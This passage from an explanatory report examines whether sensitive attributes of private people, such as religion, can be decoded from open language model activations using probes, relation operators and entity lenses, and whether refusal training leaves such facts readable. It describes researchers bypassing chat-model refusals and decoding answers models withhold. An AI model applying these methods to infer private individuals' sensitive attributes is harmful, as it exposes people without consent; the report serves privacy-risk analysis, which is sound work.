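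Barenholtz also measured how much of the score depended on using a language model. Word vectors are an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, based on which words tend to appear near it. The same kind of probe, trained on the average of the vectors for the words in a name, reached an *R*² of 0.42 to 0.57. A name can be informative even to someone who has never heard of the person. For example, "Blanche of Castile" suggests the Middle Ages. More than half of the score was therefore available from the names alone, at least with the better word vectors.

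The rest does seem to depend on the individual. Fixed vectors built from each person's Wikipedia article, which reflect the person and not just the words in the name, reached 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2 7B on the same people. Barenholtz uses this result to question whether models contain anything like a timeline, since ordinary word associations would be enough to produce it. The distinction hardly matters for privacy, because an association between a person and the vocabulary of their century is still stored information about that person.

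Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, probed for political ideology, which is closer to a sensitive attribute. They studied 552 American politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress, whose voting records place them on a scale from liberal to conservative. They prompted three chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, for a statement by each named politician. They then trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head for half of the politicians and tested it on the other half. In each model, the best probe's ranking of the unseen politicians had a correlation of about 0.85 with the ranking from their voting records, and averaging the probes from the 32 best heads raised this slightly.

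Kim and colleagues tested whether the models had only memorised the politicians' published voting scores. They applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that named 400 news outlets instead of politicians. The predictions correlated with independent ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80, so the probes had detected something more general than voting scores.

Even so, the probes may have detected little beyond party, which is public knowledge for legislators. If two parties of equal size don't overlap on the scale, a probe that identifies the party but ranks its members at random will reach a correlation of 0.75, and one that gives every member of a party the same value will reach 0.87. The prompt also states that the person is a politician, and the probes take their input from the point where the model is about to speak in that person's voice. Predicting the attribute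 from a bare name in an unrelated sentence, such as one about groundwater, is much harder.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five open pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, using 866 well-known people and seven attributes: gender, religion, occupation, main language, and century, city and country of birth. They used Anthropic's Claude model to compile the list of people, with instructions to leave out uncertain cases, which favours the best-documented people. The probes were tested on people left out of training and ranked every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible answer. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

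The average score for people was 0.69 at the best layer, which was between half and four-fifths of the way through the models, and 0.44 at the starting vector. Before the first layer, the vector for the last token of a name contains no information about the rest of the name. Unless the surname is famous enough to have its own token, the probe can only have learned which answers are common and which name endings go with them. So the probes could get a good part of the 0.69 even if the model had stored nothing about the person. Because the average covers all seven attributes, it doesn't show how well the probes predict religion. To check their own data, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on a human-curated collection of facts, using only those the models could state. The probes ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common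 answer.

Everyone in these studies is much better documented than Oskarby. A result from Gurnee and Tegmark hints that probes do worse on less familiar names. Their probes located places around the world with an *R*² of 0.88 to 0.91, but places within New York City with only 0.22 to 0.36. They attribute the lower scores to most of the city's entries being obscure.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

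A model may also store more than its replies suggest. Shrivastava and Holtzman could often decode answers that chat models refused to give, but a model that does not refuse can also fail to produce an answer it has stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in three open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, chosen because the answers are hard to guess.

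For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the true one if it was missing. They then defined the model's knowledge of the answer, relative to some way of scoring the candidates, as

*K* = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all right–wrong pairs)

An external score uses only what the model outputs, such as the probability it gives to an answer, or the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. Its average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000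 attempts.

However, this probe judges answers supplied to it, so an outsider trying to learn the name of a person's spouse would first have to put the right name on the list. Using the probe to choose the best of the model's candidate answers raised accuracy only from 21% to 24%, though it reached 32% when the true answers were included.

That obstacle is much smaller for religion, because a dozen candidates cover almost everyone. An outsider could pair the question about Oskarby with each religion and see which one the probe scores highest. But a short list also makes the right answer easy to guess. Gekhman and colleagues chose questions that avoid this problem, so their 40% advantage is weak evidence of how such a test would perform.

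### Memory or a guess from the name

A probe for religion could do well on public figures from twenty countries by predicting the most common religion for each person's background. The model might represent only which country a person comes from, and the probe might learn from its training labels that Danes are mostly Lutheran. Gurnee and Tegmark warn that their maps could have the same problem, because if a model represents only which country a place is in, a probe can assign each country its latitude and produce a decent map that the model doesn't contain. Alternatively, the model itself might associate certain names with certain religions, and the probe might pick up that association.

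Researchers use several controls against such errors, and they rule out different things. Testing on people who were not in the training set shows that the probe hasn't just memorised its examples, but it doesn't rule out guesses based on group, which work as well for Danes outside the training set as for those in it. Leaving out whole groups is a stricter test. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out an entire century, their probe's accuracy for historical figures barely fell. Barenholtz left out a fifth of the historical figures at a time, in blocks by year of death, and the *R*² for Llama-2 7B dropped from 0.78 to 0.19. For religion, one could train a probe on people from every country except Denmark and test whether it still identifies Danish Quakers.

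Another control is to shuffle the labels so that each person gets somebody else's answer. A probe that still does well is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. In the study of American politicians, shuffling reduced the correlation from about 0.85 to about 0.15. The remaining correlation probably arose because the researchers had so many attention heads to choose from. But shuffling also breaks the connection between names and answers, so a probe that only guesses from a person's group will pass this test.

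Invented names address the problem more directly, since a model can't have stored anything about a person who doesn't exist. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) finds the words that the hidden state for a name favours more than the hidden state for a generic phrase such as "a person" does, then compares the results for real and fictional names. It found "alternating current" for Tesla and "radioactivity" for Curie, but only fragments of the names themselves for fictional people. The model's confidence was a much poorer guide to whether a name was real, because the model predicted a specific height for the fictional Mount Silverhorn with almost the same certainty as for the real Mount Cook.

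For Oskarby, the invented names would have to be typically Danish. If the probe predicts "Quaker" for her and "Lutheran" for nearly all the invented names, the model may well have stored something about her. Even a high score for her is no reason to think so if it falls in the middle of the scores for those names.

The fourth control trains the same probe on the name alone, as Barenholtz did with word vectors, and counts only the improvement over that baseline as a sign of stored facts. The baseline needs to be strong because a large model was trained on far more text than the word vectors were, and it may have learned finer associations between names and religions. It could then beat the baseline by guessing better from the name, without having stored facts about anyone. Invented names avoid this problem because they go through the same model as the real ones.

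### How many of the flags would be right

Even a probe that passes these tests can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the attribute is rare. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 people have the attribute, and that a probe correctly flags 80% of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly does not flag 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Have the attribute | Don't have it | Total |
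|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,350 flags, 400 are right, or about 30%. The probe is right about 89.5% of the 10,000 people, while always answering "no" would be right about 95%. For half of its flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the probe would need a specificity of almost 96%. The share of correct flags falls as the attribute gets rarer. If one person in a thousand had it, the same probe would produce 8 true flags and 999 false ones among 10,000 people.

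The probe can still help someone who wants to find members of a minority. In the first case, a flag raises the chance that a person has the attribute from 5% to 30%, and no flag lowers it to about 1%. An unscrupulous employer or police force might consider that good enough for drawing up a list, which would contain 400 people who have the attribute and 950 who don't.

Repeated attempts can also make a chance result look meaningful. For an attribute with two possible values, a coin flip is right half the time, and the chance that at least one of five flips is right is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Someone who tries five layers or five prompt wordings and reports that one gave the correct answer has done no better than five coin flips. The study of American politicians chose the best of about a thousand attention heads, so the right baseline is its result with shuffled labels. Anyone testing a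 probe on Oskarby would have to choose the layer, prompt and threshold using data on other people before looking at her readout.

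## Relation operators: using the model's own computation to read an attribute

A probe learns from labelled examples, often hundreds or thousands, and someone who wants to read people's religion from a model's activations may not have that many. A relation operator needs only about eight, because it approximates the calculation the model itself performs when it completes a sentence such as "Hanne Oskarby's religion is". Most of the information comes from the model's weights and very little from the examples. Like a probe, the operator tests both whether the hidden state at her name contains her religion and whether an outsider can decode it.

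### Building an operator from eight examples

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They call the operator a linear relational embedding (LRE), after an older scheme for representing relations as linear maps.

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let *s* be the hidden state at the last token of the name, at some middle layer. Let *o* be the hidden state at the end of the prompt after the last layer, from which the model picks the first token of its answer, "trumpet". Everything the model computes between the two is a function of *s*:

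*o* = *F*(*s*)

*F* is complicated, but close to any one musician's state it is roughly linear, in the way that a short stretch of a curve is roughly straight. Its slope at that point is a table of numbers called the Jacobian, *J*, which records how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. Starting from a first musician with state *s*₁, the approximation for a nearby state is

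*F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₁) + *J*₁(*s* − *s*₁) = *J*₁*s* + [*F*(*s*₁) − *J*₁*s*₁]

The part in square brackets does not depend on *s*. Hernandez and colleagues calculate both parts for eight musicians, each time putting the other seven in front of the prompt as completed examples, and take averages:

*W* = average of *J*ᵢ

*b* = average of [*F*(*s*ᵢ) − *J*ᵢ*s*ᵢ]

The operator is then

LRE(*s*) = β*Ws* + *b*

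Here *W* turns the state for a name into a contribution to the answer, *b* is the same for everyone, and β is a single number that strengthens the person-specific part. To read a new musician's instrument, the user puts that musician's state into the formula and applies the model's final step. The most probable token is the readout.

In GPT-J, *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers. Eight labels can't determine that many, and an ordinary regression that Hernandez and colleagues fitted to eight examples matched the model less often than the operator did. For most relations, using more than five examples to build the operator made little difference. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that the examples don't even have to be ones the model gets right.

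A toy version with two numbers per state shows why the formula needs β. Suppose that the first number in a person's state records their job, and that the second is positive for Quakers and negative for Lutherans. The two numbers in the answer state are the scores for "Lutheran" and "Quaker", and the model gives whichever answer scores higher. Suppose also that the eight examples give

*W* = [0 −1; 0 1] (first row; second row) and *b* = (5, 2)

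The zeros mean that the person's job has no effect on the answer. The constant favours "Lutheran", as it might if most of the examples were Lutherans. If Oskarby's state is (4, 1), then *Ws* = (−1, 1), and the readout depends on β:

| β | β*Ws* + *b* | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 2) | Lutheran |
| 1 | (4, 3) | Lutheran |
| 2 | (3, 4) | Quaker |

At β = 2, the operator maps a neighbour's state of (4, −1) to (7, 0), so it still returns "Lutheran" for him. When β is too small, the constant dominates the output and the operator returns much the same answer for everyone.

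In real models, *W* alone is too weak because the slopes at the examples understate how much the answer changes between subjects. Hernandez and colleagues found that, for four relations, the true change was 2.5 to 4.3 times what *W* predicted. They attribute this gap to a step in the model that rescales its vectors, so a change in the size of the input does not carry through to the output. In GPT-J, raising β from 1 to 2.25 increased the operators' average agreement with the model from 43% to 59%. Even β = 0, which gives every subject the same answer, agreed with the model 17% of the time.

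### Agreement with the model is not truth

The usual measure of an operator is its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (subjects for which the operator and the model give the same first token) ÷ (all subjects tested)

If the model wrongly gives Oskarby's religion as Lutheran, a faithful operator also returns "Lutheran". Hernandez and colleagues tested their operators only on facts that the model stated correctly, so the faithful readouts in their results are also correct. This filter excluded about half of the factual examples for GPT-J, and someone trying to read a stranger's religion from the model can't apply it.

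They tested 47 relations, including facts such as a company's headquarters, common sense such as the colour of a fruit, grammar such as past tenses, and stereotypes such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. For 48% of the relations, the operators recovered the model's answer for most subjects. The operators worked especially well for grammar. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025), operators for GPT-J matched the model 95% of the time on relations between word forms and 61% of the time on other relations. The overall success rate therefore overstates how well operators read facts about people.

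Two further results bear on whether the state for the name really contains the fact. First, the operators did about as well when the prompt contained only the subject and gave no hint of the relation. So it may be enough to run the model on a neutral sentence about rainfall that mentions Oskarby. Second, Hernandez and colleagues ran the operators backwards to find how to edit a subject's state so that the model would give a different answer. After such an edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". The edits succeeded about 81% of the time on average, which suggests that the model takes its answer from the part of the state that the operator reads. A probe can succeed by finding a pattern the model never uses, and this test helps rule that out.

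### Reading the truth behind a false answer

Once someone has built an operator, they can apply it to any hidden state, whatever the model is about to output. Hernandez and colleagues call this use the attribute lens. They tested it on two kinds of prompt designed to make GPT-J give a false answer. One kind stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and left a third copy unfinished. The other stated it once and told the model to repeat the sentence exactly. For the England prompts, the researchers applied the capital-city operator to the hidden state at the last mention of England. They used 11,891 prompts of each kind, covering many relations.

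| | True answer ranked first | True answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output, false statement repeated | 2% | 41% |
| Attribute lens, same prompts | 54% | 71% |
| Model's output, instruction to repeat | 3% | 25% |
| Attribute lens, same prompts | 63% | 78% |

A model can therefore encode a true answer in its state for a name while producing a false one. This is good evidence for the general idea behind reading activations, but refusing is different from being baited. The bait changed only the prompt. Refusal training, which GPT-J did not have, changes the weights and could in principle alter either the state for the name or the later steps that read it. The researchers also chose facts that GPT-J stated correctly without the bait. If a model always refuses a question, there may be no such answer to compare with.

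Refusals also make the operator harder to build. It reproduces the model's output after the name, so if the model responds to questions about religion with "I can't share that", a perfectly faithful operator returns "I", the first word of the refusal. Someone would have to build the operator from prompts that the model still completes, perhaps about public figures or in the form of a list, and it might not carry over to Oskarby.

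### Why capital cities are easier than fathers

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurements on OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model, for the 28 relations whose subjects are names of people, countries, companies and the like. The operators matched the model on 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of fathers. The table compares some of these results with those for GPT-J. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Rohweder and colleagues also counted facts that the model got wrong. They also chose β and the layer using the same subjects they scored, which tends to inflate the operators' scores.

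| Relation | Different answers in the data | GPT-J | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 24 | 88% | 87.5% |
| Religion associated with a name | 5 | 80% | 97% |
| Gender associated with a name | 2 | 80% | 53% |
| Person's native language | 30 | 65% | 92% |
| Person's occupation | 31 | 49% | 71% |
| Person's university | 69 | 64% | 59% |
| Person's mother | 962 | 14% | 7% |
| Person's father | 968 | 7% | 7.5% |
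| Company's chief executive | 287 | 6% | 5% |

Hernandez and colleagues classify the relation in the religion row as a bias. It pairs 31 names with the religion people associate with each, so a high score means that the operator reproduces the model's stereotypes. In this report's terms, it reads a group guess. Neither study measured how well an operator reads a particular person's religion.

One reason for the spread is the number of possible answers. The constant *b* supplies the right kind of answer, such as a sport or a city, and when there are only a few candidates, even a weak signal in the person's state can determine which one ranks first. Rohweder and colleagues showed this by removing the part of the operator that depends on the subject. The constant alone gave the right sport for 6 of 24 athletes and the right playing position for 7, but the right capital for none of 22 countries.

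Gender is the extreme case because there are only two candidates, so an operator can look informative by elimination even if the model has stored nothing about the person. In GPT-J, the operator for the gender of a name worked best on the starting vector, before any layer had processed the name, so the information it reads must come from the name itself. An operator can also look informative when the list of answers is skewed. The operator for a landmark's continent matched OLMo-3-7B 92% of the time, but Merullo and colleagues point out that 74% of the landmarks in that dataset are in Antarctica.

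Scoring by the first token can also inflate the results. OLMo-3-7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the university data, so an operator that returned "University" for everyone would have scored 59%, the same as the real operator. For the birth and election years of presidents, the operators at first seemed perfect, but the tokenizer separated the space before a year from its digits, and the operator's output and the model's had matched only on the space. After Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, the scores fell to 74% and 79%. Even the low score for fathers may be too high, since more than half of the fathers' names share a first token with another father's name.

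The number of answers can't be the whole explanation, because each country also has its own capital. Rohweder and colleagues argue that the other main factor is salience, meaning how readily the subject's name evokes the answer. They had the model write freely about each subject and checked whether the answer came up. The model mentioned the country for 96% of cities, the capital for 29% of countries, and the father for only 11% of people. Since most text about Oskarby concerns groundwater, a model that had learned she was a Quaker might still rarely mention her religion.

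An operator can also fail on facts that the model has stored. GPT-J gave the right father for about 206 of the 991 people in the dataset, yet the operator reproduced only 7% of those answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that when there are very many possible answers, the model uses a more complicated process spread over several layers. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) compared operators with probes trained on thousands of sentences. The probes found linear information about a sentence's language and tense where the operators mostly failed, and the operators' results depended heavily on the choice of β. A wrong or empty readout for Oskarby would therefore not show that the model did not store her religion.

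### Broad properties and specific relations

An operator for "religion of" might not read anything specific to that relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied operators built for one relation to the subjects of another. Operators for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were largely interchangeable, with an accuracy of around 65%. The operator for occupations did better on characteristics than the one built for characteristics. Operators also worked across several relations that involve a country, such as the country of a landmark and the main language of a country.

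Christ and colleagues conclude that operators mostly extract broad properties. The 47 operators were so similar that the researchers could replace their 788 million numbers with fewer than a million and still get more accurate answers than with the original method. However, on subjects they had not seen, the compressed operators did moderately better than always giving the most common answer, averaging 42% accuracy compared with 30% across a larger set of 79 relations.

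This is a problem for anyone trying to read a stored attribute. Like a probe, a religion operator built from eight bishops, rabbis and imams may read only the usual religion of a person's group, and return "Lutheran" for Oskarby. The same finding also raises a privacy concern, because a single operator that isolates religion could work on many kinds of subject. Christ and colleagues warn that isolating properties such as gender, nationality and religion could expose sensitive attributes without people's consent.

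*Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) turns operators into classifiers. The researchers ran an operator backwards from an answer, such as "France", to find the direction in the hidden state that corresponds to being in France. They then chose the answer whose direction best matched a new subject's state. On Llama-2 7B, the method was right 81% of the time, compared with 73% for a standard linear probe. It also uses all the tokens of an answer, which avoids the "University" problem. But it needs several subjects that share an answer, so the researchers left out relations in which every subject has a different answer.

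### Reading what a name evokes

Each operator reads one relation, but the Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, isn't specific to any relation. It averages the slopes between a middle layer and the last layer across a thousand varied prompts, and across the current and all later positions in each prompt. Multiplying a hidden state by this average and applying the model's final step gives a ranked list of words that the state inclines the model to produce, now or later.

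Rohweder and colleagues adapted it into an entity lens, which reads what a particular name evokes. They put about eight subjects of the same type, such as eight people, into the prompt "… is known for" and calculate the Jacobian for each. The simpler version of the lens is

*EL*(*s*) = average of *J*ᵢ*s*

and the contrastive version first subtracts the state of each reference subject:

*EL*(*s*) = average of *J*ᵢ(*s* − *s*ᵢ)

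Neither version receives any information about religion, fathers or capitals. Even so, relations whose answers ranked high in the contrastive lens tended to have faithful operators. The correlation was 0.74 across the 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B and 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. Whether an operator works seems to depend largely on what the name already evokes. The correlation also depends on the wording of the neutral prompt, and in one Qwen model it ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 across different wordings.

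The choice of reference subjects matters even more for people who differ from their group. In a test on native language, the contrastive lens ranked "French" 47th for typical French speakers when the eight reference people were not French speakers. When the references were French speakers, it ranked "French" 665th, because the subtraction cancelled what the subjects and references had in common. For people who spoke other languages, French references helped, and the model's answer ranked about 6th, compared with about 93rd with the other references. Similarly, someone could compare Oskarby with eight Danish Lutherans to cancel the group guess and bring out whatever is unusual about her. That might be her religion, if the model has stored it, but it could just as well be something unrelated to religion, such as groundwater.

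Failing to find a fact with such a lens is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Anthropic says recalling simple facts does not depend on the representations that the Jacobian lens picks out. The basic lens also reads only single tokens, so it can easily miss names and phrases.

### When a better-known namesake takes over

The entity lens sometimes described the wrong person. For an actor who shares a surname with a law firm known for its work on whistleblowing, the top token was "whistlebl". For another actor, the top five tokens included "Jewish" and "Israel", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to a rabbi with the same surname. The last few tokens of a name seem to influence the output most, and the actors' different first names did not correct the errors.

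If a Lutheran bishop called Oskarby were well known in Denmark, a readout for the hydrologist could therefore be about the bishop. Such an error is hard to notice because the readout may be a correctly stored fact about somebody else, rather than a random answer or a guess based on the group. Testing invented Danish names would reveal the error only if some of them used the surname Oskarby.

A name alone can't distinguish two people who share it exactly. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on records of people from the Mongol world. Given only the names, all five failed on every item in which two different people had identical names. Details such as dates and relatives can distinguish such people, as a town or profession might for Oskarby.

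### Little-known people, addresses and identity numbers

These studies tested operators on famous or well-documented subjects, so applying their results to private individuals is an inference. The closest evidence comes from a test by Rohweder and colleagues on 22 countries for which OLMo-3-7B correctly gave both the capital and the largest city. The capital-city operator was right for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 the researchers had added, which appear less often in text. Some errors were famous cities associated with the country, such as Paris for Morocco. If an operator were reading a little-known person's religion, the equivalent error would be to return the best-known religion of that person's country.

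Merullo and colleagues counted how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training data. Operators that allowed nearly perfect edits formed consistently once the pairs in a relation appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B and about 2,000 times for GPT-J. Oskarby's name and "Quaker" appear together once. These thresholds are averages for whole relations, not minimums for each person, so an operator built from famous people could still work on someone obscure. But it would work only if the model had stored that person's religion in the same form, which is unlikely after a single mention.

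An operator will return a value even for someone the model doesn't know. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models about invented subjects. The models were more likely to make up an answer instead of declining when the relation was one that a linear map fits well, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. So the attributes that are easiest to read for famous people may also be the ones for which a model is most likely to make up a plausible value for a stranger.

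Home addresses and identity numbers look much harder to read with an operator than religion or gender. As with fathers, almost everyone has a different one, and it rarely appears thousands of times next to the person's name. Addresses and identity numbers also span many tokens, and a standard operator returns only the first, which might be a single digit of an identity number. But a model may still output these details when given the text that preceded them in training, as the Pythia models did with some email addresses and phone numbers.

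## What refusal training leaves in place

Most of the probes and relation operators described so far read facts that a model would readily output, but the chat model refuses questions about Oskarby's religion. Suppose the base model learned from the newsletter that she is a Quaker, and that someone could read this from the hidden state for her name. According to the fourth premise of the argument against releasing weights, refusal training leaves the fact in that hidden state.

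### Four states of a fact

After refusal training, the fact that Oskarby is a Quaker could be in any of four states:

- **Absent.** Nothing in the weights links her to Quakers, either because the model never learned the fact or because later training removed it.
- **Present but not decodable.** The weights contain the fact, but no available probe or relation operator can recover it from the hidden states.
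- **Decodable but not said.** A probe or operator can recover the fact, but the model doesn't state it when asked.
- **Said.** The model answers "Quaker".

A refusal rules out only the last of these, and only for the question the user asked. The model may still answer a different question, and a better tool may be able to read a fact that a linear probe misses.

The premise is that refusal training stops a model from stating a fact but leaves the fact decodable from its activations. Testing this requires a comparison with the base model, because if a readout from the chat model fails, refusal training may have removed the fact, or the base model may never have encoded it.

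Refusals alone can't show what a model's hidden states contain, because two models can give the same replies while their hidden states differ. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) took pairs of small Qwen1.5 models, trained one model in each pair on harmful examples, and then gave both the same safety training. Both models then refused almost all harmful requests, but words for harmful goals and methods were generally easier to read from the hidden states of the model that had seen the examples.

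*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a model withholding an answer that can still be decoded from its activations. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with about 7 billion parameters, questions with two possible answers and told it not to reveal the right one. The model never gave the answer, but a linear probe recovered it perfectly from the hidden state at the token where the refusal began.

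However, these refusals came from an instruction in the prompt, not from training. The instruction mentioned a correct option, which may have led the model to work out which option was correct. The whole question was also in the prompt, and the model didn't have to recall anything about a person.

### Probing for refused answers

Shrivastava and Holtzman studied refusals that do come from training. They used three small open chat models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters: Google's gemma-2-2b-it and gemma-2-9b-it, and Yi-6B-Chat. They asked the models for numbers about four kinds of subject.

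| Subjects | How many | Examples of attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Countries and territories | 222 | Homicide rate, life expectancy, average IQ |
| Occupations | 939 | Share of women, divorce rate, share with a criminal record |
| Political leaders since 1989 | 2,282 | Height, number of children, net worth |
| Invented people | 1,000 | Age, income, hours of sleep |

The researchers chose questions that a model might refuse because they are harmful or because it can't know the answer. They bypassed the refusals and used the numbers the models gave as labels for their probes.

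Next, they ran each model on a neutral sentence saying only that a document described the subject. They saved the hidden state at the last token and trained a separate ridge probe for each layer, the kind of probe Gurnee and Tegmark had used for historical figures. The sentence didn't mention divorce or homicide, so the probe could use only information the model supplied about the subject without being prompted for it. They scored each probe by the correlation between its predictions and the model's answers for subjects outside the training set.

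In gemma-2-9b-it, the correlations were around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. They were clearly lower in the two smaller models, though many were still around 0.6. The probes did best on countries, and predicted the models' answers about a country's average IQ with correlations above 0.8.

A probe with a correlation of 0.7 can sort occupations roughly into high and low, but its estimate for any one occupation may be far from the model's answer. Even with the best possible scaling, the typical error of predictions with correlation *r* is √(1 − *r*²) times the error from always guessing the average, or 71% of that error for a correlation of 0.7 and 44% for 0.9. The reported scores are also slightly inflated because Shrivastava and Holtzman picked the best layer for each attribute using the same subjects on which they reported the result.

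The models refused 63% of these questions on average, ranging from 48% for Yi-6B-Chat to 88% for gemma-2-2b-it. When asked for the share of women in an occupation, gemma-2-9b-it refused only 10% of the time, and it never refused to estimate an occupation's yearly income. If the model rarely refuses to give an attribute, reading it from the hidden states is ordinary probing and reveals little about refusal. But the model refused more than 90% of the questions on six of the twelve occupation attributes, including divorce and criminal records. The probes did well on most of the twelve, so at least some of the strong results must concern answers that the model withholds.

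A model pushed into answering might also make up a number. If it did so at random, a probe couldn't predict the answer from the hidden state of a neutral sentence. It might still improvise partly in response to the prompt, so Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on hidden states from the prompts that had produced the answers. With one of their two ways of getting round the refusals, these probes improved on the original ones by more than 0.1 in nearly every case. With the other, the change ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a gain of 0.9. Some improvisation therefore seems likely, but in many cases the hidden state for the subject already contained much of what the model went on to answer.

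### From the base model to the refusing model

If refusal training leaves the hidden state for a subject largely unchanged, a probe trained on the base model should also work on the chat model. Shrivastava and Holtzman tested this on their three models. They trained probes on the hidden states and answers of the base versions, which don't refuse, then applied the probes unchanged to the chat versions' hidden states and compared the predictions with the chat versions' answers.

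For many attributes, especially those of countries, the base model's probe did about as well as one trained on the chat model. It often did much worse for political leaders and invented people, mostly on attributes where the chat model's probe also did badly.

If a probe trained on the base model still works on the chat model, that is evidence that post-training left the information in place, because the probe's weights fit one particular arrangement of numbers in the hidden state. Failure is harder to interpret, since the two models may simply give different answers to the same question.

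The result is more useful as evidence than as an attack, because anyone with the base model could look for Oskarby's religion in it directly.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran a similar test on larger models, but for a different property: whether a request is harmful. Tsatsos trained the probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them to two later versions of each, the developer's chat version and a version trained on reasoning written by a stronger model.

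The direction in the hidden states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes worked about as well as before. Tsatsos measured this with the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect probe). The AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the main set of requests and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set.

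Geometry explains part of this. If the separating direction turns by an angle θ, a fixed probe still captures cos θ of the separation between the two groups, or 87% for a 30° turn. In the versions trained on a stronger model's reasoning, the probes kept 88% to 98%, slightly more than expected from the rotation alone.

But a model has to recognise harmful requests to refuse them, so there is good reason to expect post-training to preserve this information. There is no similar reason to expect it to preserve information about Oskarby's religion, though there is no obvious reason to expect it to remove that information either. The probes also relied partly on how a request sounds, and flagged 29% to 42% of the requests in the second set that sounded harmful but were not. A probe for religion might similarly flag people whose names sound Catholic.

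### Whether the models use the information

Information could remain in the hidden states without affecting anything the model does. Shrivastava and Holtzman therefore also checked their probes against the model's answers to comparison questions, such as which of two countries has more income inequality. They sampled 15,000 pairs for each kind of subject. Chat models typically refuse these questions too, so the researchers again got around the refusals.

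From the choices they estimated a score *s* for every subject, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise results into a ranking:

P(*i* chosen over *j*) = exp(*sᵢ*) ÷ [exp(*sᵢ*) + exp(*sⱼ*)]

A subject gets a high score if the model often chooses it, especially over other subjects with high scores. For gemma-2-9b-it, the ranking from these scores correlated above 0.7 with the ranking from the probe for two attributes of occupations, average IQ and the share of women. The probes from the base model had also transferred best on these two attributes. The model refused 80% of the direct questions about an occupation's IQ, but only 10% of those about the share of women.

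Agreement was higher on average for countries, perhaps partly because of the sampling. With 15,000 pairs, each country appears in about 135 comparisons, each occupation in about 32 and each political leader in about 13. Fewer comparisons make the scores noisier, which lowers the correlation even if the model is perfectly consistent.

Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the models actively use the information. That seems plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence. The probe's predictions and the model's choices could both depend on something broader, such as the prestige of an occupation, and the comparisons were questions that the model would normally refuse to answer. The researchers worry that a model might recommend easier courses to someone whose occupation it associates with a low IQ, but they did not test this kind of advice, which a model would normally give without refusing.

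### Groups and individuals

The strong results are about groups. Refusal training left small models' associations with countries and occupations readable from a neutral sentence, often in the same form as in the base model. If the same is true of religion, someone who downloads a model could read which religion it associates with Danes or with hydrologists, and use that to guess Oskarby's religion from group membership.

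Even for groups, the probes may have read fewer separate attributes than the list suggests. If a model represented little more than a country's wealth, its answers about life expectancy, infant mortality and corruption could still be fairly predictable. Christ and colleagues found that relation operators tend to read broad properties like this, and a linear probe could do the same.

The results for individuals were weaker. For the invented people, whom the prompts described as fictional, a successful probe could only have picked up a guess based on the name. Political leaders offered a better chance of finding a stored fact behind a refusal, because attributes such as height and number of children are often on record. The results for them may have been weak because the models hadn't stored the numbers, because they represent them in a form that a linear probe misses, or because their answers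 vary too much to predict.

Shrivastava and Holtzman did not compare the models' answers with any records, and many of the attributes they studied have no reliable true value. They also limited the study to attributes with numerical values, which leaves out religion, sexual orientation and most diagnoses.

The fourth premise is therefore well supported for what small models associate with groups. The study did not directly test whether it holds for a stored fact about a private person, though it provides an analogy.

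### Models trained to keep a secret

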